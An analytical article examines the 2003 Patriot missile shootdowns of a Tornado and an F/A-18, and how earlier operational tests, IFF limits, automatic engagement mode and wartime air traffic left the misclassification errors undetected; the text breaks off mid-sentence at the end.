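# The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003: what earlier tests had shown and what they had missed

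## How a Patriot battery classified and engaged targets in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. In April Patriot fire brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), citing a newspaper report, describes a third incident, in which a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had apparently locked on to it. Nobody was hurt.

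The software made a different mistake in each shootdown. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the Patriot's radar. It reported a tactical ballistic missile, a short-range missile that follows a largely unpowered arc, where the F/A-18 was flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recorded one error of each kind, but many summaries merge them. The software uses different evidence for each classification, so a test that exposes one error may not expose the other.

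### The battery and its crew

A battery, or fire unit, is the smallest Patriot unit that can fight alone. It has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers, plus a generator truck and radio masts. The radar steers its beam electronically rather than by turning its flat antenna, so it can search the sky, follow targets, send identification signals and guide missiles in flight. According to the US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. It is a shielded cabin on a truck, with two consoles and a communications post. One console operator starts and monitors engagements. The other is responsible for making sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

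The battalion command post, which in 1987 directed up to six batteries, has no radar of its own. It builds its picture of the sky from what the batteries send, and it links them to neighbouring battalions and higher headquarters.

The Army wrote the 1987 manual before upgrading Patriot in 1988 and 1990 to counter ballistic missiles, so the manual's details apply mainly to aircraft. A later handbook chapter, the US Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, describes the same main equipment and broad order of engagement. The missiles had changed more, and by 2003 batteries had both the PAC-2, which explodes close to its target, and the newer PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it.

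### From echo to track

An engagement begins with a search. Software steers the radar beam through an assigned sector of sky and, when echoes return, opens a track, which is a running record of one supposed object's position and motion. Once the track is stable, the battery sends it by data link to the battalion command post, which compares it with tracks from other batteries. If two tracks match, the command post sends back whatever the rest of the battalion already knows about the object, including its identity. A battery with a poor link to its battalion loses this information.

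Every later step depends on the track, because the crew in its closed cabin cannot see the sky and the software has only the radar's measurements and the replies to its signals. But some tracks are false, meaning that they have no real object behind them or follow a path that no real object is flying. US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, instead writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews fired at a false ballistic missile track and the aircraft happened to be nearby.

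### What is it, and whose is it?

Once the system has a stable track, it has to determine two things, which Hawley puts as "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" Classification determines the kind of object, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification determines whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile. Correctly classifying an F/A-18 as an aircraft does not tell the crew its nationality.

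Patriot classified objects largely by flight profile, meaning how they moved. A tactical ballistic missile has a distinctive profile. The US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) explains that its rocket burns only in the first part of the flight, after which it coasts along a ballistic path, whereas a cruise missile has an air-breathing engine and flies much as an aeroplane does. An anti-radiation missile is harder to tell from an aircraft, because it flies towards the radar, often descending, and a friendly jet descending to a nearby airfield may do the same. In the mid-1990s the Army was adding software that used flight-profile data to recognise anti-radiation missiles in flight, as well as the aircraft that might be carrying them. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) lists this software among the upgrades then awaiting an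 operational test.

The classifier was not a trained model; the computer checked each track against criteria that people had programmed in advance. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Rules of this kind always classify the same measurements in the same way. If they are broad enough to match a descending friendly aircraft, they will match the next one that descends the same way, and a test can reveal this only if somebody flies or simulates that descent. The classification can also change in mid-flight, because the software keeps checking the track as it develops.

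### The IFF question

The battery uses identification friend or foe (IFF) to check whether an aircraft is friendly. It sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. Two of the five IFF modes matter here: the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the encrypted Mode 4.

In the sequence that the US Army set out in 1987, Patriot automatically classified a track as a "true friend" if it gave a valid Mode 4 reply, even if an operator had marked it as something else, and cancelled any engagement in preparation. A Mode 1 reply only put the engagement on hold.

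When a track gave no Mode 4 reply, the software scored it. It added points when the track met friendly criteria, such as by staying in a safe passage corridor, and subtracted points when the track entered prohibited airspace or gave off jamming signals. Every few seconds it converted the total into an identity. A high enough total made the track a friend or an assumed friend, a low enough total made it hostile, and anything between left it unknown. Soldiers could choose among three sets of points, for peace, for rising tension and for war, but they could not change the point values, which the Army keeps classified.

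An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence of what the target is. Enemy aircraft, missiles, and friendly aircraft with broken transponders all fail to reply. A battery without the right codes also gets no usable reply from a working transponder.

The US Army handbook lists classification and identification as separate functions of the radar, but they overlapped for anti-radiation missiles. The Ministry of Defence found that the software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. A missing reply, which is evidence of whose side an object is on, was therefore also used to decide what kind of object it was. By the same logic, a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the missile classification as well as the shot.

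### Why the word "missile" changed the procedure

A Patriot crew had to determine whether an aircraft on the display was friendly, but mostly did not face this problem with missiles. No friendly aircraft flies like a ballistic missile, and a ballistic missile falling towards coalition troops in the spring of 2003 could be presumed Iraqi. An anti-radiation missile heading for the radar endangers the crew whoever launched it. Once the software had classified an object as either type of missile, it therefore mattered much less whose it was, and the checks meant to protect friendly aircraft no longer applied.

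The label also changed what the battery was allowed to do. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence. Patriot's task in Iraq was defence against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it "had no assigned air defense role", but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew had no general authority to shoot down an unidentified aircraft. If the track was labelled an anti-radiation missile, however, the self-defence rules applied and the battery could fire on its own authority, as one did at the Tornado. Patriot units also did not need specific Air Force permission for each shot at a ballistic missile. The Air Force imposed that requirement, and withdrew the right of self-defence, only after the loss of the F/A-18.

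Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, wondered why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the air. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that a system unable to tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. The crews did not think they were shooting at aircraft, but Coyle's objection still applies to the rules, because they made permission to fire depend on the software's classification.

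### Deciding to fire

Once a track counted as a threat, the software worked out how long the crew could afford to wait. The 1987 manual defines a "time to last launch":

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the Patriot missile

Suppose a target is 60 seconds away from the place it threatens and a Patriot missile needs 25 seconds to get there. The crew then has 35 seconds to launch a missile that will still protect the place. When the remaining time reaches zero, a missile launched immediately meets the target at the edge of the defended area. Below zero, the target may arrive first. The software ranked targets in a queue using this remaining time, the importance of the threatened place and the missile's flight time, and re-evaluated the queue every second. It treated the battery itself as a defended place only if soldiers had entered it as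 one.

The crew saw the result as symbols on a screen. If there was time, an operator could select a symbol to see figures for that track. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire after seeing the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

In the semi-automatic engagement mode, Patriot then fired only if a person authorised the shot, while in automatic mode it fired unless a person stopped it. The US Army provided for a pause before an automatic launch, the "operator override time", which soldiers could set from 0 to 30 seconds. Automatic mode came from an earlier system for shooting down long-range missiles, and the argument for using it in Patriot is speed. Hawley, who criticises how the Army used it, accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for people to take direct part in each step, so they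 can only supervise.

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic", with operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The mode is less clear for the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic operation. These accounts could both be true if the crew did little more than act on the system's output, but we can't determine from the mode alone how much the operators decided.

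### Launch and the chance to abort

Before launch, the software checked that the target was still eligible, chose a launcher and sent a final IFF query. A Mode 4 reply still cancelled the shot. If the IFF equipment was not working, the 1987 sequence skipped the query and continued. The launcher also had to be at ready status. A battery could therefore stay in automatic mode and hold its fire by keeping its launchers on standby, but returning one to ready then removed the last barrier to a launch.

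The radar first steers the missile towards a predicted meeting point. Near the end of the flight, a PAC-2 picks up radar energy reflected from the target and relays it to the ground, where the battery's computer works out course corrections. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker and homes on what the seeker finds. Hawley believes that this is how a missile sent after a false track came to hit the F/A-18.

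An operator could still abort a missile after launch, and in the 1987 system, switching off the radar's transmissions destroyed any Patriot missile in flight. Aborting helps only if the crew learns something new in the seconds before the missile reaches its target.

### Developmental and operational tests

The US military tests a system like this in two main ways. A developmental test checks whether the equipment meets its technical specification. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the equipment under conditions meant to resemble war, usually later, shortly before it goes into service. A classifier can pass the developmental test and do badly in the operational one, because a specification lists only the targets its writers thought of.

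The 1996 plan by Ash and colleagues describes the developmental and operational tests of one set of Patriot upgrades. The developmental test, in October and November 1995, supplied most of the data for the technical evaluators. The operational test was due to start in May 1996 at White Sands Missile Range and Fort Bliss. It would use "representative soldiers", live aircraft that the batteries would track without firing, and two Patriot missiles fired at two targets. Much of the remaining data would come from the Flight Mission Simulator, which feeds simulated targets into real Patriot hardware. Because the test included only two real shots, the simulator had to supply most of the variety of situations, and it could present only those that someone had programmed.

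One of the measures the plan weighted most heavily was the proportion of targets that the system evaluated correctly. So seven years before the war, the Army already intended to count classification errors. However, the measure covered only real or simulated targets. It would fall if the software mistook an aircraft for a missile, but a false track would not change it because no target was there to count.

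## Patriot's automatic mode and its tests before the war

Patriot took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system that the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles and operated briefly in the 1970s. Hawley learned this when he asked one of the prime contractor's engineers where the mode's engagement logic had come from. The claim rests on that conversation, but it would explain why the mode suited Safeguard's task so much better than Patriot's.

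Safeguard's designers expected it to fight in a nuclear war, at the edge of space. Once the crew had permission to begin, the computer ran most of the battle. Almost anything falling on the defended area in such a war would be a warhead or a decoy, and wasting an interceptor would do far less harm than missing a warhead. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so mistakes in classification and identification are more likely and more harmful. Yet its automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

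From the late 1970s until the Army fielded Patriot in the mid-1980s, Hawley worked on development studies for the system. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to use it. The studies suggested that it should not be, at least for aircraft, because the engagement logic was too "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When a track looks partly like a friend and partly like a threat, a person can wait or ask someone, but fixed rules have to classify it as one or the other. In its first guidance, the Army therefore told units not to use automatic mode, but kept the mode in the system in case a war with the Soviet Union required it.

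In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles because semi-automatic mode was too slow for ballistic missiles. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode and kept using it. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of friendly-fire "close calls" during the war, which he attributes to classification and identification problems in automatic mode. If the reports were accurate, these problems had appeared in combat 12 years before the invasion of Iraq. But he gives no dates, units or aircraft, and Patriot did not shoot down a friendly aircraft in that war.

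In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the air defence community about relying on automatic mode. He based it on general research into how people work with automated systems and on his own experience with air defence. The paper is evidence that somebody inside the Army's research system foresaw the danger of trusting Patriot too much, but it is not a test result and does not establish that Patriot had ever mistaken a particular aircraft for a missile.

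In the Army's plan for the 1996 operational test, Ash and colleagues specified semi-automatic mode for aircraft and automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The test was meant to resemble normal use, so automatic mode was the ordinary setting against ballistic missiles five years after the Gulf War. They gave no separate setting for anti-radiation missiles, which they classed as a special kind of non-ballistic target.

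### What counted as a correct classification

The Army upgraded Patriot to its PAC-3 standard in three steps. The 1996 test covered the second, Configuration-2, which ran on a software release called Post-Deployment Build 4 (PDB-4). The test shows what the Army chose to measure when it introduced the software for recognising anti-radiation missiles, but it cannot show how the 2003 version behaved, because the Army took later software to Iraq.

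That software, which relied partly on flight profiles, was there to protect the radar, so the planners measured its value partly by survival, as the proportion of single simulated anti-radiation missile attacks that a battery came through. Broad criteria help a battery survive, because they make early recognition easier, but they also match more aircraft. To judge the software fairly, a tester needs two figures:

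detection rate = anti-radiation missiles labelled as such ÷ anti-radiation missiles presented

false alarm rate = aircraft labelled as anti-radiation missiles ÷ aircraft presented

The plan measured the detection rate for anti-radiation missiles separately, but not the false alarm rate. Software that labelled every object an anti-radiation missile would have a perfect detection rate despite being useless. False alarms could affect the results only through a broader score, the proportion of all non-ballistic targets that the system "correctly evaluated".

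An overall score can hide a serious error. The plan scheduled 216 live aircraft presentations, 28 of them friendly. If the software had labelled two of the friendly aircraft as anti-radiation missiles and classified everything else correctly, it would have scored 99 per cent on the live flights (214 out of 216) despite being wrong about 7 per cent of the friendly aircraft.

The score might not even have reflected the error. The Army required Patriot to sort objects into ballistic missiles and everything else, with anti-radiation missiles as a special category of "everything else". If the evaluators scored only that main division, they would have marked Patriot correct when it mistook a jet for an anti-radiation missile, since neither is a ballistic missile.

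The percentages that Patriot had to reach are classified, and the public version of the plan leaves them blank. The evaluators would judge overall mission performance favourably if Patriot classified and intercepted more of its targets than the previous version had. An upgrade could therefore pass by doing better on average, even if it introduced a new kind of mistake.

The Army set a maximum percentage of "erroneous engagements". Two of the measures for this criterion were the proportion of non-threatening objects that the system classified as threatening and the proportion that it engaged. Under the underlying requirement, Patriot was not to waste missiles on decoys and other aids that help an attacker get through, "spurious targets", artillery shells or friendly missiles. Friendly aircraft are not on that list, although they would fit the wider phrase "non-threatening objects". A false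 track would presumably count as a spurious target.

By 1996 the Army had written down a measure that could have counted both of the errors Patriot made in 2003. Ash and colleagues left it out of the 1996 test and postponed it to the first full operational test of the next software release, PDB-5, which would include a further improvement in classification. That improvement gave the radar high range resolution, according to *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, a report for fiscal year 1998 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that oversees such tests. A radar with high range resolution measures an echo in fine slices of distance, which can reveal something of the object's size and shape as well as its motion. It was reasonable to wait for better equipment before testing how well Patriot avoided wrong shots. But in the meantime the Army relied on a test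 without this measure to field Configuration-2, which had new software for recognising anti-radiation missiles.

### The live flights

The main part of the 1996 test consisted of three exercises of 72 hours each in the desert north of Fort Bliss. The Army would use a reduced battalion of three batteries and one battalion command post. The crews would move, set up, maintain their equipment and track real aircraft. The plan set out the following live presentations:

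| | Fixed-wing aircraft | Helicopters | Drones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 154 | 18 | 16 | 188 |
| Friendly | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 16 | 216 |

Averaged over the three exercises, this comes to one aircraft an hour. Safety rules excluded night flights, so traffic would have been heavier during the day, but it was still light. Enemy aircraft made up 87 per cent of the presentations, so a crew that assumed every aircraft on its screen was hostile would usually have been right.

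The planners scheduled 140 of the 216 presentations with radar jamming and 70 with the crews in full chemical protective suits. They varied the crews' permission to fire, from holding fire to shooting at anything not known to be friendly. For the hostile aircraft, they used flight profiles that the Army's air defence school had approved as representative of the threat.

The 1996 plan contains no comparable description of how the friendly aircraft should fly. The testers were to put the details of each scenario in a separate document, so some friendly jets may have descended towards a battery as if to land behind it, but the plan did not require this. The testers would have learned little more from ten jets crossing the area at a steady height than from one.

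Even if the friendly flights had been varied, 20 jets would have been a small sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of the paths friendly jets fly in wartime matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. With 20 paths picked at random, the testers would have had about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no error. In a campaign with thousands of flights, the same software would have made the mistake many times.

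The plan covered IFF to some extent. The staff setting up the battalion's defences had to enter the IFF tables, rules of engagement and airspace control measures, and the batteries would use both manual and automatic identification. One metric was the number of non-ballistic targets the system correctly identified as friendly, hostile or unknown. However, the list of test variables does not include a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a battery without the right codes. This gap also affected classification, because the software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of an anti-radiation missile. If every friendly aircraft in the test replied properly, the test could not have shown how the software would classify one that did not.

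The test used very few radars. The three Patriot batteries could have three radars transmitting, and a Navy E-2C Hawkeye, an aircraft with a large search radar, would send target data to the command post. The planners added a Marine Corps air control unit, a brigade operations centre and the command post of a neighbouring Patriot battalion, mainly to produce realistic message traffic. In Iraq, Patriot units worked among far more radars and aircraft.

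Ash and colleagues planned to record interference from other military transmitters, which they treated as an interoperability issue. They would compare how well the upgraded and older systems exchanged voice and data while other equipment was transmitting, and observers would note each incident, its source and its effect on the mission. Hawley later attributed the false ballistic missile track in the F/A-18 shootdown to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The planned test might have caught interference of that kind if an observer had recognised that it produced a false track, but the planners were looking for lost messages.

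The plan's chapter on how to run the test lists some of the test's limits. Aviation rules restricted the jamming that aircraft could direct at the batteries, and terrain and range boundaries restricted flight paths. The controllers also scripted the flight paths to give the batteries a clear line of sight, which ensured that each flight produced data but made the traffic more orderly than real traffic. Safety and cost ruled out real attacks by anti-radiation missiles. In the chapter on how to evaluate the results, however, the entry under "Evaluation limitations" is "None".

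### What the simulator supplied

Nobody could fire a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot crew, so the evidence on how well the software recognised these missiles had to come from the Flight Mission Simulator. Three crews from each of the three batteries were to face a scenario called MT23E at least twice, for a total of at least 18 runs in the five days set aside.

Repeating one scenario is a good way to compare crews, because any difference in the results comes from the people and not the targets, but it is a poor way to find flight paths that confuse the software, because the paths are much the same each time. The designers based the scenarios on a future war in south-west Asia, with cases set around Riyadh, Masqat and Cairo. In the Riyadh case, the battalion had to fight aircraft and ballistic missiles together. The Army was therefore rehearsing for the right region, and the planners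 thought the desert at Fort Bliss closely matched its terrain.

Nobody had ever formally validated the simulator by checking that its simulated targets looked to Patriot like real ones, even though the Army had used it in technical and operational tests since the early 1980s. The planners intended to accredit it using existing data and a pilot test in late April 1996, in time for the recorded trials on 6 May. That left about ten days from the start of the pilot test to fix any problems it exposed. If the programmers of the software and of the simulator drew on the same intelligence about how these missiles fly, a high score would show only that their assumptions agreed, and would provide no evidence about aircraft.

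The test would end with live fire to check whether a battery could handle two kinds of target at once. The battery was to fire at a target drone standing in for an aircraft and, at nearly the same moment, at an old Patriot missile standing in for a short-range ballistic missile. Both targets represented enemy threats, and the crew knew it had come to the range to shoot.

Coyle, who after the shootdowns criticised the rules under which Patriot had fired, was the Pentagon's director of operational testing in 1996 and approved this plan. The Army ran the test in May and June of that year. DOT&E later reported that the Army had conducted it "successfully" and had completed an assessment in August. By 1998 the Army had fielded Configuration-2. Because DOT&E's public account gives no figures for classification, "successfully" could mean that Patriot classified nearly everything correctly, or only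 that the Army carried out the test as planned and Patriot did better than before.

### The PAC-3 tests of 2002

The postponed criterion on erroneous engagements was supposed to be applied in the first full operational test of PAC-3, with PDB-5 software and the new missile. In 1996 the Army expected to field this version in fiscal year 1999. Trouble with the missile's seeker delayed it, and the Army did not hold the test until 2002.

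Before then, the new missile had succeeded in 11 developmental tests, nine of them against aircraft, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, according to FlightGlobal. A programme representative called the tests "scenario realistic and threat representative" and said that DOT&E had certified them as such. "Threat representative" means that the targets resembled enemy weapons. It does not indicate whether friendly aircraft were present or whether the software could tell them from the targets.

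The operational flight tests went worse. Boese (2002) reported in *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* that by June 2002 the system had failed in some way in each of its last four intercept tests. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the US missile defence programmes, was disappointed but recommended that the Army keep fielding it. The public argument that summer was about whether the missiles would launch and hit their targets.

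One of these flights did test classification. The Army used a target made from the motors of old Minuteman missiles, with a warhead section that separated in flight. Patriot had to recognise a fast object with a small radar echo as a ballistic missile and pick it out from the debris around it. Patriot hit the target, although a second interceptor failed to launch. The flight showed that Patriot could recognise a difficult ballistic missile, but in the F/A-18 shootdown the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

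In the introduction to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002*, the director complained of pressure to send inadequately tested systems to war. He also wrote that each service's test ranges were too limited, and too poorly connected with the others, to test consistently in joint conditions, with Army, Navy and Air Force equipment working together. He was describing US weapons in general, and Patriot was not among the four programmes he named for departing from their approved test plans.

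The next year's report, DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003*, does discuss Patriot in its introduction. PAC-3 had finished its operational test before the Army deployed it, but it had not shown that it could "ripple fire", or launch missiles in quick succession at one target, which is the standard method against ballistic missiles. A software fault had caused an early failure. The Army corrected it, and in Iraq the system engaged two ballistic missiles with ripple fire. The director wrote the introduction after Patriot had killed three friendly airmen, but he did not mention them in it.

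DOT&E was franker in its account for the 2004 fiscal year, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. It concluded that PAC-3 was effective in the operational test against "a limited set of threats", but that both the test and the war had "revealed significant problems". DOT&E thus publicly acknowledged that Patriot had significant problems before the invasion, but it did not name them, so the account alone cannot show that misclassification was one of them. The account also omits the rate of erroneous engagements, a figure the Army had promised six years before the 2002 test.

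According to the same account, the Army had only one Flight Mission Simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. Testing one battery cannot show what happens when several batteries observe the same sky and their tracks disagree. DOT&E suggested buying one or two more simulators so the Army could test a whole battalion. It also wanted air defence tests held during joint and coalition exercises, with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons. In 1996 the planners had put three batteries in the field together, but with little traffic and no simulated missiles. In 2002 the simulator could produce heavier traffic, but only for one battery.

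### The evidence that Patriot had misclassified tracks

Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that a "series of Patriot operational tests" had indicated that the automated engagement logic was prone to misclassifying tracks. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Later software upgrades did not fully deal with the problem. Information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures either, and users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles.

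This report is better evidence than Hawley's memories of 1991, because he and his colleagues had read documents from the Army's inquiries into the shootdowns, as well as Patriot test reports and human-factors assessments from the mid-1980s onwards. He was also criticising his own profession, which he thought had failed to raise the alarm. But the report carries a notice that its findings are not an official Army position, and Hawley does not name the tests, count the errors or describe any misclassified tracks.

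Hawley could have meant any of several tests. According to Ash and colleagues, the Army tested each Patriot upgrade operationally before fielding it, including a combined developmental and operational test in 1992 and a further operational test in 1993. The faults they list from 1993 are slow set-up, slow reloading, unreliable remote launchers and missing support and training plans. They do not list misclassification, but this is weak evidence against Hawley, because the Army held the 1993 test to fill gaps in its data on whether Patriot was practical to operate and maintain, not on how well it recognised targets.

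Hawley goes a little further in his 2017 memoir, writing that operational tests after the Gulf War had produced "some of the same kinds of incidents" as in 2003. This suggests that soldiers in tests had engaged, or nearly engaged, friendly aircraft, and had not just seen a wrong symbol on a screen. However, the memoir is a recollection, and the 2007 report is more cautious about the pre-war tests.

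It is very likely that Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests before 2003 and that people in the Army knew. Hawley had read the test reports, and DOT&E independently confirms that the last test before the war exposed significant problems. Coyle's criticism after the shootdowns is consistent with this, but it is a former official's opinion on how the Army should have used a system that confused missiles with aircraft, not a published test finding. It is much less certain that any test had produced either of the two specific errors of 2003, because "track misclassification" could cover both or only milder errors, such as confusing one type of ballistic missile with another.

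The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry and the full Defense Science Board study of Patriot's performance are the documents most likely to settle this, but they are classified. Only a summary of the study is public.

### The crew as an untested safeguard

A misclassified track does not have to end in a shot, because an operator may notice the error. The risk depends on both steps:

chance of a wrong shot = chance that the software misclassifies the track × chance that the crew fails to catch it

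If the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100 and crews catch nine out of ten of these errors, one in 1,000 is in danger. If crews catch none, one in 100 is in danger. A known fault in the software may therefore be tolerable, as long as somebody has measured how often crews catch the errors.

The Army assumed that operators would make up for the known weakness in classification, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption. His review found that assessments of Patriot's operators had focused on the layout of controls and displays and on soldiers' answers to questionnaires. These methods can show that a symbol is hard to read, but they are unlikely to show that a crew will believe a wrong symbol, because the soldiers answering the questions believe it too.

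The 1996 plan supports his view. Ash and colleagues included a section on whether trained soldiers could operate the upgraded system. They asked whether the upgrades needed more people, whether the equipment fitted men and women of different sizes, and whether it was safe and user-friendly. For the engagement itself, they measured the "probability of successful launch decision" and how reliably the command reached the launcher. They had no measure for crews correctly holding fire because they doubted the software's classification of a target as a threat.

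## Air traffic and radar conditions in Iraq compared with the tests

Between 19 March and 18 April 2003, coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, or individual flights, in the campaign against Iraq. This figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary that the air commander's staff compiled as the campaign ended. It excludes special operations flights, Army helicopters and some allied flights, so the true total was higher. Fighters flew about half of the sorties, and tankers and transports flew most of the rest. Coalition aircraft averaged more than 57 sorties an hour over the 720 hours, compared with the one aircraft an hour scheduled in the 1996 test plan.

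Up to 40 US Patriot batteries and 22 from four allied countries operated beneath this traffic. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. These missiles were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range left the crews little time to react.

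The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, and dividing 41,000 flights by nine missiles gives about 4,600. Other missile counts give a lower ratio. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more missiles that Patriot did not engage because of where they were going to land. The Air Force listed 19 surface-to-surface missile launches in all, which would make the ratio about 2,200 to 1.

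Elliott reported in *Roche, Jumper give Senate war update* that, a week into the war, the US Air Force Secretary told senators the Iraqi air force had not flown a single sortie against the coalition. Iraqi jets never counterattacked later either, according to Trench Art's article on the F-16 incident, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war.

### What the mix of traffic did to a threat label

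The proportion of friends to enemies affects how far a crew can trust a threat label. If the software recognised every real threat but also labelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a threat, it would give 188 correct threat labels and probably no wrong ones in the live part of the 1996 test, which had 188 hostile and 28 friendly presentations. In Iraq, with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, it would give nine correct labels and about 41 wrong ones. The software would be equally accurate in both cases, but a crew in Iraq that believed every threat label would be wrong about four times out of five.

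The balance was even worse for anti-radiation missiles, which armed forces usually launch from aircraft. Iraq's aircraft were on the ground, so the 408 that the coalition fired were probably the only ones in the sky. If so, every track that a Patriot display showed as a hostile anti-radiation missile was misidentified, even if the software rarely made that mistake.

The coalition also fired 955 cruise missiles, which the sortie count does not include, and ballistic missiles of its own. Most would have flown away from the Patriot batteries towards Iraqi targets. Still, the sky over Iraq contained friendly objects of every kind that Patriot had to classify.

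### How the tests compared

The table compares the war with the two main operational tests for which public documents exist. "Documented" facts come from an official source or a press report of one, and "inferred" facts follow indirectly from such sources. The 1996 column shows what the Army planned.

| Condition | 1996 test | 2002 test | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly traffic | 28 live presentations in 216 hours (documented) | Unknown | 41,404 sorties in 720 hours (documented) |
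| Number of Patriot radars | 3 (documented) | 1 at a time with the simulator (documented) | Up to 62 (documented) |
| Spacing of radars | Within one test range (documented); exact distances unknown | Not applicable to a single battery (inferred) | Unknown |
| IFF reliability | Normal replies (inferred) | Failures not realistically simulated (inferred) | Poor in Mode 4 (documented); failure rate unknown |
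| Links between units | Working, because testers checked them first (inferred) | Not tested between simulated batteries (inferred) | Patchy, sometimes weak (documented) |
| Mix of threats | 188 hostile live presentations; missile attacks simulated (documented) | A "limited set" (documented); proportions unknown | 19 surface-to-surface missiles (documented); no Iraqi air attacks (documented) |

The Army has not published a map of the wartime batteries, so it is impossible to say how many radars covered the same piece of sky. The number matters because overlapping radars may help create false tracks. Three radars form three pairs that could interfere, while 62 radars form 1,891. In most of those pairs the radars were too far apart to interfere, but even a small fraction of the pairs would far exceed what the 1996 test could reproduce.

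Rare faults also had much more time to appear during the war. Three batteries running for 216 hours accumulate 648 hours of radar operation. If 62 batteries ran throughout the 720 hours, they accumulated 44,640, nearly 70 times as many. If a radar produced a dangerous false track once every 10,000 hours on average, there would have been about a 6 per cent chance of one appearing during the test, and four or five would have been expected during the war.

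### IFF and the links between units

After the war, an Army centre that collects lessons from operations prepared a briefing on friendly fire. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing said that electronic identification had "low reliability" and that the Army already knew this. Earlier tests and exercises in south-west Asia had positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board likewise found that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises as well as in the war.

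One cause was the number of radars sending IFF requests. Tests and exercises had shown that too many requests at once could overload a transponder. An overloaded transponder is not broken, and it would probably work well in a test with three batteries and one radar aircraft. The coalition assigned 39 radar aircraft, E-2s and E-3s, to the Iraq campaign, in addition to the Patriot batteries and other systems that send IFF requests.

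The single simulator in the 2002 test probably did not realistically reproduce overloaded or silent transponders. In its report for fiscal year 2011, DOT&E was still recommending that the Army upgrade Patriot's simulators to model IFF systems.

The test planners also tried to make sure the communication links worked. Before live flights in 1996, Ash and colleagues planned to check the data-link network with special equipment, partly to avoid expensive delays. This is a sensible way to get usable data from each flight, but it removes the unreliable communications that crews face in war. The Army briefing called communications in Iraq a "choke point" and said some units lacked continuous access to the shared air picture.

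A battery without that picture could also be working from outdated airspace rules. The Air Force estimated that each day its staff managed 1,200 airspace control measures, such as corridors and restricted zones, and changed the airspace order about 12 times. Since the software scored aircraft partly on whether they stayed in a safe corridor, a battery that missed a change could give a poor score to an aircraft whose pilot was following the current order.

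Coyle had reported in 1995 that, in tests, different services and weapons used different message formats, terms and methods for deciding whether two tracks were the same object. Better links alone would not have removed every error, because the Army required Patriot to assume that data from outside the battalion was true. A wrong identity could therefore spread to a battery that had made no mistake.

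### A one-in-a-million error

Even an extremely rare classification error becomes likely when there are enough chances for it to happen. The Defense Science Board made this point by rounding the deployment to 60 batteries and estimating that possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". If every battery had seen every sortie, the total would be:

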